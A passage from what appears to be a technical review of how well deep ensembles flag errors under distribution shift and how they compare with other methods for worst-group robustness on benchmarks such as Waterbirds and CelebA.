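The variance between members was 0.001 for both ensembles before the shift, and its rise afterward was a clear warning in both cases. Under the shift, the deep ensemble's members disagreed five times as much as BatchEnsemble's, although the two ensembles made errors of about the same size. Both ensembles' error estimates were too high, while the single network's were far too low. The ensembles' uncertainty was better at ranking predictions by error than its absolute values suggest. When the researchers kept only the predictions with the lowest uncertainty, both ensembles' errors fell, and the pattern was similar under shift.

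### Outlining organs in medical scans

A segmentation model labels each point in a scan, for instance to outline an organ. The Dice score measures the overlap between two outlines, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. Hospitals could use disagreement between models to decide which outlines a doctor should check.

A popular segmentation program, nnU-Net, trains five models by cross-validation, so each learns from a different 80% of the data. In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) surveyed studies that estimate uncertainty in segmentation. Of ten that reported using a deep ensemble, seven had used cross-validation models instead. Members of such an ensemble may disagree about a rare condition just because some were trained without any examples of it.

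Kirscher and colleagues compared the two designs on pelvic MRI scans, abdominal CT scans and photographs of the retina, using five members in each ensemble. The outlines were about equally accurate. The deep ensembles' average calibration error was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points lower than the other design's 19 to 20 percent. This may be partly because each member of a deep ensemble had more training data, as it was trained on the full dataset.

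Kirscher and colleagues tested failure detection by ranking scans by the average mismatch between members' outlines (one minus the Dice score). The deep ensembles' AURC was lower on all three datasets, but only by 0.002 to 0.004, and none of the differences was statistically significant. They nevertheless recommend deep ensembles for failure detection. Neither design was consistently better on shifted data, such as scans from another hospital. One of the shifted test sets contained only four patients, so a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

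Combining programs that work differently can also produce disagreement. Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*, combined three programs that outline the hippocampus, a brain structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Two are neural networks, and the third matches the scan to a set of example scans. The programs also learned from different groups of patients.

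The researchers counted an outline as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.82. They chose an uncertainty threshold on 30% of the outlines and tested it on the rest:

| Measure | Failures caught | Flagged outlines that were failures |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 91.7% | 44.2% |
| Mutual information | 83% | About 35% |

Entropy flagged about 35 of every 100 outlines, and a doctor reviewing those would find about 15 failures. Entropy also did better when the researchers defined failure by the distance between outlines, catching 88.9% of failures against 55.6% for mutual information. Mutual information, which measures only the uncertainty that comes from disagreement, was therefore less useful than entropy, which measures the total. These figures come from only 59 patients, and the researchers chose a separate threshold for each dataset, which requires expert outlines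 from each new setting.

Programs that differ by design can also disagree for harmless reasons. Experts define the hippocampus's boundary in several ways, so two programs may draw different outlines that are each correct by the definition they learned. This could explain some of the false alarms.

### Predicting the effects of actions

A world model is a network that predicts how a situation will change after an action. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, examined five world models of a simulated running animal, trained with different random seeds. When the actions came from a policy for the task, and so resembled the training data, disagreement among the models ranked the prediction errors well (ρ = 0.678). When the actions were random, disagreement gave no detectable indication of which predictions were worse (ρ = 0.027, 95% confidence interval −0.029 to 0.080).

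Vakalis also varied the starting situation and the later actions separately. Moving either away from the training data weakened the correlation. All five models used the same frozen network to encode images, which may have led to shared errors, although the experiment didn't test this.

An obvious remedy is to combine disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. An equal mixture of the two slightly improved the ranking for these five models. Vakalis then applied the same mixture, without changes, to two other families of world models on the same task:

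| World models | Disagreement alone | Distance alone | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

The mixture did worse than disagreement alone in both cases. Disagreement was still the best of the three signals, but its value varied widely between families, so a developer can't assume that a correlation measured on one kind of model will hold for another. Vakalis also cites a finding by Berger and colleagues that disagreement can fall as a world model predicts further ahead, even as its physical errors grow.

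### Familiar-looking inputs that break a correlation

An image of a landbird over water may be unusual only in combining the two. *Shifts* (2021), which introduced a collection of datasets with real distribution shifts, is optimistic that an ensemble will reveal its uncertainty in such cases, because each member has different spurious correlations and their predictions will therefore differ. Few studies appear to have tested this directly. A good test would use images that differ from the training data only in the spurious feature and check whether members disagree more on the ones the ensemble gets wrong.

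Wimmer and colleagues ran the closest experiment, using coloured digits, but their main test images showed a digit that none of the ensembles had been trained on. How much the members of an ensemble disagreed on that digit still depended heavily on whether the training data contained a strong colour shortcut. A disagreement threshold that detects unfamiliar inputs for one ensemble may therefore miss them for another.

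*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) reports a simpler test in which ten pixels identified the digit in every training image but not in the test images. The loss below is the average negative log probability of the right digit:

| Architecture | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, deep ensemble | Loss, one network | Loss, deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 88.70% | 88.73% | 0.527 | 0.527 |
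| Convolutional | 48.63% | 72.99% | 2.206 | 1.041 |

The experiment didn't measure disagreement, but the losses allow a rough inference. Abe and colleagues' identity implies that averaging lowers the loss by exactly the ensemble's diversity, which can't be negative for any image. If the single network was typical of the members, the fully connected ensemble had almost no diversity, so its members must have given the right digit nearly the same probability on almost every image, including the 11% that the ensemble misclassified. The convolutional members, trained with the same planted shortcut, differed a great deal, so their disagreement could have served as a warning.

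*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can be most confident where it is wrong. Active learning means choosing which examples to label, usually those the model is least certain about. Let s describe a bird's shape and b its background, where s is positive for a waterbird and b is positive for water. The true label depends only on s. If s and b nearly always have the same sign in training, a classifier may learn to answer "waterbird" whenever s + b is above zero.

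A waterbird on land might have s = 1 and b = −3, and a less distinctive waterbird on water might have s = b = 0.5. The sums are −2 and 1. The classifier gets the first bird wrong but is more confident about it than about the second, because the first is twice as far from the decision boundary. Active learning would select the second bird for labeling, and its label would add little. Ensemble members that had all learned this rule would agree about both birds.

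Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues propose averaging uncertainty over groups of images, such as all those from one camera or region. They prove that, in a simplified linear model, images that break the spurious correlation have higher uncertainty on average, though many individual ones do not. In their experiments, choosing groups by average uncertainty improved worst-group accuracy. They measured uncertainty as the average entropy of predictions made with dropout, so the result doesn't show that a deep ensemble's disagreement would work equally well.

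A shortcut can also make a model look more certain on familiar data. In *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), adding a spurious patch to images of Japanese characters sharply lowered the entropy of an ensemble of linear models, and heat maps showed that the models relied on the patch. A developer who saw only the low entropy could wrongly conclude that the task was easy.

Training members to disagree may help. Pagliardini and colleagues compared two-member ensembles on inputs far from the decision boundary and found that D-BAT, which trains members this way, gave high uncertainty where an ordinary deep ensemble did not. However, those inputs were also far from familiar data, so the comparison didn't test ordinary-looking images that break a correlation.

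### Language models with several adapters

An ensemble of five copies of a large language model may not fit in memory. In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) had all members share one pretrained model and gave each its own LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters. These ensembles consistently improved accuracy and uncertainty estimates compared with fine-tuning a single model.

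*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) applies the same idea to image and language tasks and reports that adapters produced more diverse members, better accuracy and better uncertainty estimates than separate networks. Sharing parameters therefore doesn't always make members nearly identical, although it did in Zamyatin and colleagues' BatchEnsemble.

These results predate the largest current models. Adapters may inherit common errors from their base model, as Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models with shared pretraining did. Fine-tuning does not penalize adapters for relying on a misleading correlation if that correlation still holds in the fine-tuning data.

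### How much agreement is worth

Agreement between ensemble members makes a prediction more likely to be right, but how much more depends on how often the members make the same mistake. Suppose two language models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the answers they agree on are right about 98% of the time. If both are wrong on 15% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, that figure falls to about 89%.

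| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 75% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 1.3% | 9% |
| Accuracy when they agree | 98% | 89% |
| Share of one model's errors that the other repeats | 7% | 45% |

In the case with shared errors, a developer who reviews only disagreements would miss nearly half of each model's mistakes. The developer can't tell from a test on familiar data which column will apply after a shift, because a cue that helps both models on familiar data can cause errors in both after the shift.

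High disagreement is easier to interpret than low disagreement. If two members choose different classes and only one class can be correct, at least one member is wrong, whatever the shift. Disagreement is therefore a sensible basis for withholding a prediction, sending it to a person or choosing examples to label. The developer still needs labelled examples from the deployment setting to decide how much disagreement should trigger a review, because the scale of disagreement varies with the method and the training data.

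An ensemble's members may show low disagreement because they are all right, because they share a shortcut, or because they are nearly the same model, as in BatchEnsemble. They may also have learned the same hedged prediction, as in Young's collapse theorem. Disagreement alone can't distinguish these cases, so a developer also has to check a random sample of the predictions on which the members agree.

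## Comparison with other methods that need no information about the shift

A deep ensemble needs only labelled training data. Several other methods are also described as working without group labels, but some of them use help that an ensemble does not, and a comparison has to account for this.

### What each method has to work with

| What the developer has | What it reveals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
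| Labelled training data only | Nothing about the shift | Deep ensembles, one larger network |
| Group labels on validation data, for choosing settings | Which settings leave a group behind | Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure |
| Unlabelled data from the shifted distribution | Which combinations of features occur | D-BAT, DivDis |
| Group labels on data used for training | Which examples break the correlation | Deep feature reweighting, group DRO |

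The order is only rough, because the two middle rows involve different kinds of help. To label groups, someone must already know which feature is spurious. The developer can collect unlabelled images without knowing this, but the images have to come from the deployment setting.

The methods in the second row don't train on group labels, but tuning with those labels can decide whether they work. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, collected published worst-group accuracies for Just Train Twice (JTT) and Learning from Failure (LfF) on CelebA, the celebrity portraits in which few blond people are men:

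| Method | Tuned with group labels | Tuned without group labels |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| LfF | 77.2% | 24.4% |

Without group labels for tuning, both methods did worse than ordinary training, which scored 44.6% in the same comparison. The two columns come from different papers, so other differences between the experiments may explain part of the gap.

A validation set can also help without any group labels, if it is more balanced than the training set. The group counts that Luo and colleagues list show that this is true of Waterbirds but not of CelebA:

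| Dataset | Rare combination | Share of its class in training | Share of its class in validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| CelebA | Blond man | 5.7% | 6.0% |

On Waterbirds, a developer who picks the model with the best average validation accuracy will reject models that rely on the background, but on CelebA the same procedure does not identify models that rely on the spurious correlation.

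Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which freezes a trained network and refits its last layer on held-out data, shows the effect. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) lists DFR's worst-group accuracy with and without group labels. On Waterbirds, where the validation set is already balanced, the accuracy is 89.0% either way. On CelebA, it falls from 86.3% with group labels to 73.7% without them.

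Researchers don't always agree on how to classify a method. To and colleagues report 90.4% on Waterbirds for automatic feature reweighting (AFR), a relative of DFR, in their table of results without group labels. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the same figure among methods that use group labels to choose their settings.

### Which groups gain from an ensemble

Averaging can raise overall accuracy without helping the group that needs it most. Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, tested this with ensembles of 20 networks that had the same architecture, settings and training data. They used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For each architecture they found the ten classes on which a single network did worst and the ten on which it did best. The results for ResNet-50 were:

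| Dataset | Ten worst classes, one network | Ten worst classes, ensemble | Ten best classes, one network | Ten best classes, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 50.7% | 58.3% | 92.4% | 93.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 22.0% | 28.1% | 86.2% | 87.4% |

Average accuracy levelled off after four or five members, while accuracy on the worst classes kept rising well beyond that, in some cases up to 50 members. The gap between the gain on the worst classes and the average gain also widened on corrupted images. On the worst CIFAR-100 classes, the largest relative gain was 20% at the mildest level of corruption and 40% at the most severe.

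This design probably exaggerates the difference. A class can be among a network's ten worst partly because that training run went badly for it by chance, and an ensemble would then look better on the class even if averaging favoured no group. For the same reason, the design understates the ensemble's benefit on the network's best classes. Ko and colleagues' experiment on CelebA avoids this problem because the groups were fixed beforehand. Accuracy on the male group (evidently blond men, given how low the figures are) rose from 9.4% with one ResNet-18 to 21.8% with an ensemble, while overall accuracy rose from 92.0% to 94.0%.

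Kenfack and colleagues also found that ensembling improved worst-group accuracy more than average accuracy, though their gains were smaller. They combined small networks by majority vote instead of averaging probabilities. Worst-group accuracy rose by 5.2 points on Waterbirds and 4.9 on CelebA, while average accuracy rose by 0.6 and 0.1. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity, worst-group accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, less than the variation between training runs. All three tasks have two classes, so a vote can correct a mistake only when some members classify the input correctly.

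*The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) reports that ensembles can instead increase unfairness by improving predictions more for some groups than for others. The study covered 15 tasks on three image datasets, with five architectures. It suggests that this happens because the members' predictions are more diverse for some groups than for others. Ko and colleagues explain their results similarly, saying that members disagreed more often on the worst classes, so averaging could change more predictions there.

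The two findings are compatible because disagreement can be concentrated in any group. Suppose that on some of a group's images each of five members is independently right with a probability of 70%, and that on the rest all five give the same answer. On the contested images, a majority vote then gains 13.7 points over one member, as in the earlier voting calculation. The group's overall gain depends on how many of its images are contested:

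| | Contested images | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|
| Members often disagree about the group | 30% | 4.1 points |
| Members usually agree about the group | 5% | 0.7 points |

If the minority group is in the first row and the majority in the second, the ensemble narrows the gap between them. But if the members share the shortcut that harms the minority, they agree on most minority images, whether they are right or wrong, and the majority can gain more than the minority. Voting can also harm a group if its members are usually wrong on the contested images. If each member is right on only 30% of them, the gain in the first row becomes a loss of 4.1 points.

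A developer therefore can't assume that an ensemble will help the worst group, and needs group labels to check. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* found that ensembles are better calibrated than their members and more sensitive to the threshold for a positive decision. Using group labels to set a separate threshold for each group, a classical correction, removed much of the unfairness while keeping the ensemble's better performance.

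### One larger network instead of several small ones

In Kenfack and colleagues' results, an ensemble of ResNet-18 networks reached 59.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while a single ResNet-50, which has a little over twice as many parameters as one ResNet-18, reached 65.6%. On CelebA the two were almost equal, at 37.2% and 37.5%. The paper describes the ensemble's members as the same size as its small networks but also prints the same Waterbirds ensemble figures beside single ResNet-50s, so the members' size is not completely certain. Hidayat's comparison at a matching parameter count also favoured the single network.

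Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) examined the question on a much larger scale in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They collected 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. To form ensembles, they also trained ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, five times each. For shifted data, they used newly collected versions of both test sets, images of the CIFAR-10 classes from another source, and corrupted images.

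Their first question was whether disagreement adds to an ensemble's uncertainty estimate under shift. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction p as:

U(p) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

This is 0 for a certain prediction and 0.5 for an even choice between two classes. Like entropy, it splits exactly into disagreement and the members' own uncertainty:

U(p̄) = variance between members + average U(pₘ)

For example, if two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), their mean is (0.7, 0.3). The total uncertainty is 0.42, of which 0.34 is the members' average uncertainty and 0.08 is the variance between them.

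As earlier researchers had found, the variance was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, the difference in variance in every case shrank to a few percentage points, became statistically insignificant, or both. So disagreement rose under shift because the individual networks became less certain, which a single network's uncertainty can already show.

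The variance also equals the amount by which averaging lowers the Brier score, so the researchers could compare the gains from an ensemble and from a larger network on each image. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network had similar Brier scores, and their improvements over one ResNet-18 were strongly correlated across images. The ensemble's members disagreed mostly on images where a larger network would also do better.

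The second question was whether ensembles have "effective robustness", meaning that they do better on shifted images than single networks that do equally well on familiar images. Across many single networks, accuracy on familiar images closely predicts accuracy on shifted images. The ensembles had no effective robustness, because their accuracy, log loss, Brier score and calibration error under shift all followed the same trends as those of single networks. The result was the same for ensembles that mixed architectures and for substitutes that need less computation, such as dropout and BatchEnsemble.

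Abe and colleagues claim that a suitably chosen larger network can do as well as an ensemble, though they don't dispute that an ensemble does better than one of its members. Finding a suitable network may take some work, since simply widening a network didn't improve its calibration under heavier corruption in Ovadia and colleagues' tests.

It is also doubtful that the second result extends to broken spurious correlations. None of the shifted datasets was designed to break one, and accuracy on familiar data can be a very poor guide when a shortcut fails. McCoy and colleagues' BERT models, for example, were almost equally accurate on familiar sentence pairs but differed widely on misleading ones. When the two accuracies are not closely related, accuracy on familiar data gives no prediction against which to compare an ensemble's accuracy on shifted data. Disagreement may still be useful to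 a developer who already has an ensemble, since the first result shows only that other methods can provide such a warning too.

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Some methods also train more than one model, but use the first to find informative training examples rather than to vote. JTT, introduced by Liu and colleagues in 2021, has two steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited time and record which training examples it misclassifies.
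2. Train a second network from the start, giving the misclassified examples more weight.

If the first network classifies Waterbirds purely by background, it misclassifies exactly the 240 training images that break the correlation. Counting each of these 19 times in the second step gives them a total weight of 4,560, against 4,555 for the other images. The background then no longer predicts the label, so the second network has to use another feature.

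How well JTT works depends on when its first network stops training. A network that has memorised every training image, as Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model had, leaves JTT no mistakes to work with. A network stopped after a single pass through the data would make much more informative mistakes. Developers would normally use group labels to choose the best stopping time and the best weight for the mistakes, which is a likely reason JTT did poorly on CelebA without them.

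Learning from Failure (LfF; Nam et al., 2020) trains one network to rely heavily on easy cues, then gives the examples it gets wrong more weight in training a second network. This approach assumes that the first network's mistakes come mainly from the shortcut, but mislabelled or unusually difficult images also cause mistakes and gain weight too. If the shortcut predicts the label perfectly in the training data, following it produces no mistakes for the second network to learn from.

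Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, use the uncertainty of one network instead. For each of K classes the network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ, which is zero or more. The probability of class k and the uncertainty u are then:

pₖ = (eₖ + 1) / S and u = K / S, with S = Σₖ (eₖ + 1)

With two classes and no evidence for either, both probabilities are 0.5 and u is 1. With 80 units of evidence for each class, the probabilities are still 0.5 but u is 0.012. A single network can thus distinguish a lack of evidence from balanced evidence, which disagreement in a deep ensemble is also meant to do.

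After this first stage, Ye and colleagues refine the classifier on a separate calibration set, where an example has a weight of 1 if the network classified it correctly and u if it didn't. Because u can't exceed 1, the formula as printed never gives a mistake more weight than a correct prediction, although they describe it as giving more weight to misclassified examples. It does give uncertain mistakes more weight than confident ones, which could be a drawback when a shortcut produces confident mistakes. They still report better group robustness, without group labels, across several architectures and kinds of data.

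### Refitting the last layer

The methods with the most information set a standard for the rest. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method with which Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

The network can't make up for errors on the 56 waterbirds on land by doing well on the 3,498 landbirds on land. The developer has to label every training image with its group.

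DFR usually does about as well with far fewer group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks trained with ERM often learn both the intended feature and the spurious one, but give the spurious one too much weight in the last layer. DFR therefore keeps the learned features and refits only the last layer, on held-out data with equal weight for each group.

Kenfack and colleagues applied both ensembling and this kind of refitting to the same small networks, so their experiment shows how much each contributes to worst-group accuracy:

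| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.1% | 32.3% | 75.5% |
| Ensemble | 59.3% | 37.2% | 76.1% |
| One network, last layer refitted | 86.7% | 88.9% | 76.5% |
| Ensemble, last layers refitted | 90.0% | 90.3% | 76.6% |

On Waterbirds, refitting one layer with group labels raised accuracy by 32.6 points, about six times as much as ensembling did. Combining the refit with ensembling added another 3.3 points.

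The result of the refit depends on the data used as well as on the labels. Wang and colleagues fixed the features of their method, ProME, and refitted the last layer on group-balanced data from either the training set or the validation set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with training images and 92.5% with validation images. On CelebA, the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%. They attribute the difference to the size of the smallest training group, which has 56 images in Waterbirds and 1,387 in CelebA. Memorisation of those 56 images may also contribute.

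The refit can also hide differences between training methods. Four versions of ProME's first stage differed by 12.2 points in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds before the refit and by 1.3 points after it.

### Diverse Prototypical Ensembles

Diverse Prototypical Ensembles (DPE), the method of To and colleagues, puts an ensemble on top of one frozen network. A member consists of one prototype for each class, which is a point in the space of the network's features. The member assigns an image to the class whose prototype is nearest. Its probabilities are:

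P(y|x) = exp(−D(f(x), p_y)) / Σₖ exp(−D(f(x), pₖ))

Here f(x) is the feature vector of image x, and pₖ is the prototype for class k. D scales both vectors to length 1 and multiplies the distance between them by a learned constant. Suppose an image has features (0.8, 0.6), the waterbird prototype is (1, 0) and the landbird prototype is (0, 1). The distances are 0.63 and 0.89 before multiplication by the constant. With a constant of 10, the member gives "waterbird" a probability of 93%.

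The full procedure is:

1. Train a network with ERM and freeze everything except its last layer, which the prototypes replace.
2. Draw a random subset of the validation data with equal numbers from each class.
3. Train one member on this subset, with an added penalty if its prototypes are similar to those of earlier members.
4. Freeze that member and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 15 members.
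5. Average the members' probabilities.

For each class, the penalty adds up the absolute dot products between the prototypes of different members:

penalty = Σₖ Σᵢ≠ⱼ |⟨pᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾, pⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾⟩| / (n d)

The indices i and j run over the n members trained so far, and d is the number of features. The penalty is zero when the prototypes of a class are at right angles. Because it uses absolute values, a member is still penalized if its prototype is the reverse of an earlier member's. In an experiment with group labels, adding members trained on one fixed subset soon stopped helping. Training on random subsets gave further gains, and combining them with the penalty gave the best results.

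Without group labels, DPE raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 77.9% to 94.1%. This gain is far larger than a deep ensemble's, but the two methods had different data. DPE trains its prototypes on validation images, and in Waterbirds half of those birds are on the "wrong" background, so drawing equal numbers from each class also nearly balances the groups. This explains why DPE scores the same 94.1% on Waterbirds with group labels. On CelebA, where the validation set is as skewed as the training set, it scores 90.3% with group labels and 84.6% without.

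Most of the improvement also seems to come from the refit rather than from having many members. Across four datasets, To and colleagues found that 15 members gave an average relative gain of 3.7% over one, and that adding more members gave no further gain. If Waterbirds is typical of the four, a single member would reach about 91%, and the other 14 would contribute only about 3 of the 16 points gained.

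Class balance may account for part of the CelebA result. About 15% of the training portraits show blond people, so a network can do badly on blond men because it seldom predicts "blond". Reweighting the training examples by class, without group labels, reaches 82.9% in To and colleagues' table, within the margin of error of DPE's 84.6%. On CivilComments, DPE without group labels scored 68.9%, slightly below the 69.4% of the network it started from.

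The experiments without group labels may still have used such labels for tuning. To and colleagues state that they chose settings by worst-group accuracy on part of the validation set, which requires group labels, and they mention no exception for these experiments when describing the procedure. The effect may be small, since performance varied by only 1 to 2% across the settings they tried on most datasets.

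### Worst-group accuracy by information used

The table combines figures from four papers. Its last column shows which rows come from the same paper, though both Wang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues took many of their baseline figures from earlier work.

| Information used | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled training data | One small network | 54.1% | 32.3% | 75.5% | Kenfack and colleagues |
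| Labelled training data | Ensemble of small networks | 59.3% | 37.2% | 76.1% | Kenfack and colleagues |
| Labelled training data | One larger network | 65.6% | 37.5% | 75.9% | Kenfack and colleagues |
| Labelled training data | Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| Labelled training data | XRM with group DRO | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% | Wang and colleagues |
| Labelled training data and two large pretrained models | SAGE | 89.5% | 85.7% | – | Luo and colleagues |
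| Labelled validation data for training | DPE | 94.1% | 84.6% | 68.9% | To and colleagues |
| Group labels for tuning | LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | – | Luo and colleagues |
| Group labels for tuning | JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| Group labels for tuning | AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 68.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| Group labels on validation data for training | DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% | Wang and colleagues |
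| Group labels on validation data for training | DPE | 94.1% | 90.3% | 70.8% | To and colleagues |
| Group labels on validation data for training | ProME | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| Group labels on all training data | Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% | Wang and colleagues |

Small differences between papers mean little here. For a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, the four papers report worst-group accuracies from 65.6% to 77.9% on Waterbirds and from 37.5% to 66.5% on CelebA. Longer training and stronger random alterations of the images alone raised To and colleagues' baseline on CelebA from 57.6% to 66.5%. The results in the CivilComments column are even less comparable, because Wang and colleagues use the standard 16 groups, whereas Kenfack and colleagues record only whether a comment mentions any of the demographic groups. Worst-group accuracy tends to be higher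 with fewer and larger groups, so Kenfack and colleagues' 76.1% for an ensemble doesn't show that the ensemble beats group DRO, which scored 70.0%.

None of the three newer papers includes a plain deep ensemble in its main comparison, so the evidence for a gap between ensembles and the other methods is indirect. Still, the gap is too large for differences in protocol to explain. On CelebA, the ensemble's worst-group accuracy is 37.2%, while every other method in the table that tries to correct for the shortcut exceeds 77%.

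Two rows show that a method without any group labels can do much better than an ensemble. XRM infers groups from misclassified training examples, and group DRO then uses them as if they were the true groups. The results are close to those of group DRO with true labels. This can work because all three datasets contain exceptions to the correlation. Inferring groups from the training images would be much harder on the version of Waterbirds without exceptions, where Lee and colleagues' ordinary ensemble also failed.

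Luo and colleagues' method, SAGE, groups the training images by features from CLIP and fine-tunes the image generator Stable Diffusion to make more images of rare groups. It adds these to the training data and refits the last layer on a balanced synthetic set. Most of the improvement on Waterbirds appears to come from the refit. The extra training images alone raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5%, while refitting on synthetic images alone raised it to as much as 88.6%, depending on how many images the generator made per group. With a different number, accuracy fell to 84.1%, and a developer without group labels would have trouble telling which number was best. SAGE also draws on the huge image collections used to train CLIP and Stable Diffusion, which presumably show birds on many backgrounds. Most of the other image networks here start from ImageNet pretraining, which provides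 the same kind of help but less of it.

### What the methods cost

| Method | Training | Each prediction | Group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of M members | M networks | M networks | None |
| JTT | Two networks, the first often briefly | One network | Validation data, for tuning |
| LfF | Two networks at once | One network | Validation data, for tuning |
| SAGE | An image generator, then one network on twice as many images | One network | None |
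| DFR | One network and a new last layer | One network | Held-out data |
| DPE | One network and 15 sets of prototypes | One network and the prototypes | Optional |
| Group DRO | One network | One network | All training data |

Tuning can take more compute than training. A developer who tries every combination of four stopping times and three weights for JTT has to train the second network 12 times, whereas a deep ensemble of five networks needs five training runs and adds few settings to tune. Group labels can also be expensive. On CelebA, group DRO needs them for 162,770 training images, while DFR needs them for at most the 19,867 validation images.

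A deep ensemble needs the most computation per prediction. DPE needs much less because its members share one network. With a ResNet-50 and two classes, 15 members add about 61,000 parameters to a network with more than 23 million. Training takes about two minutes per member on most datasets, according to To and colleagues. Increasing the number of members from 15 to 100 raised the time per image from 3.1 to 4.5 milliseconds. But because the members all use the same frozen features, they can't recover a feature that the network failed to learn.

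Weight averaging also lets an ensemble run with the compute of one network, if the members start from the same pretrained parameters. Another option is distillation, which trains a "student" network to reproduce the averaged predictions of several "teachers". Kenfack and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the predictions of ResNet-50 teachers, without the true labels. The student's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 46.4%, compared with 54.1% when it was trained on the labels. Even when the teachers' last layers had been refitted with group labels, the student scored 82.9%, against 86.7% for a ResNet-18 refitted in the same way.

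The loss was much smaller when the student was also a ResNet-50, so Kenfack and colleagues attribute it mainly to the smaller student's limited capacity. Their own method, AGRE-KD, gives each teacher less weight the more it pushes the student in the same direction as a model known to be biased:

weight of teacher t = 1 − cos(∇ℓₜ, ∇ℓ_b)

The two gradients show how the student's parameters would change to match teacher t and the biased model b. With refitted teachers, reweighting raised the ResNet-18 student to 87.9%. With ordinary teachers, the student reached only 55.0%, about the same as training the small network on the labels and below the 59.3% that an ensemble of such networks reached. Reweighting the teachers helps the student little when all of them rely on the background.
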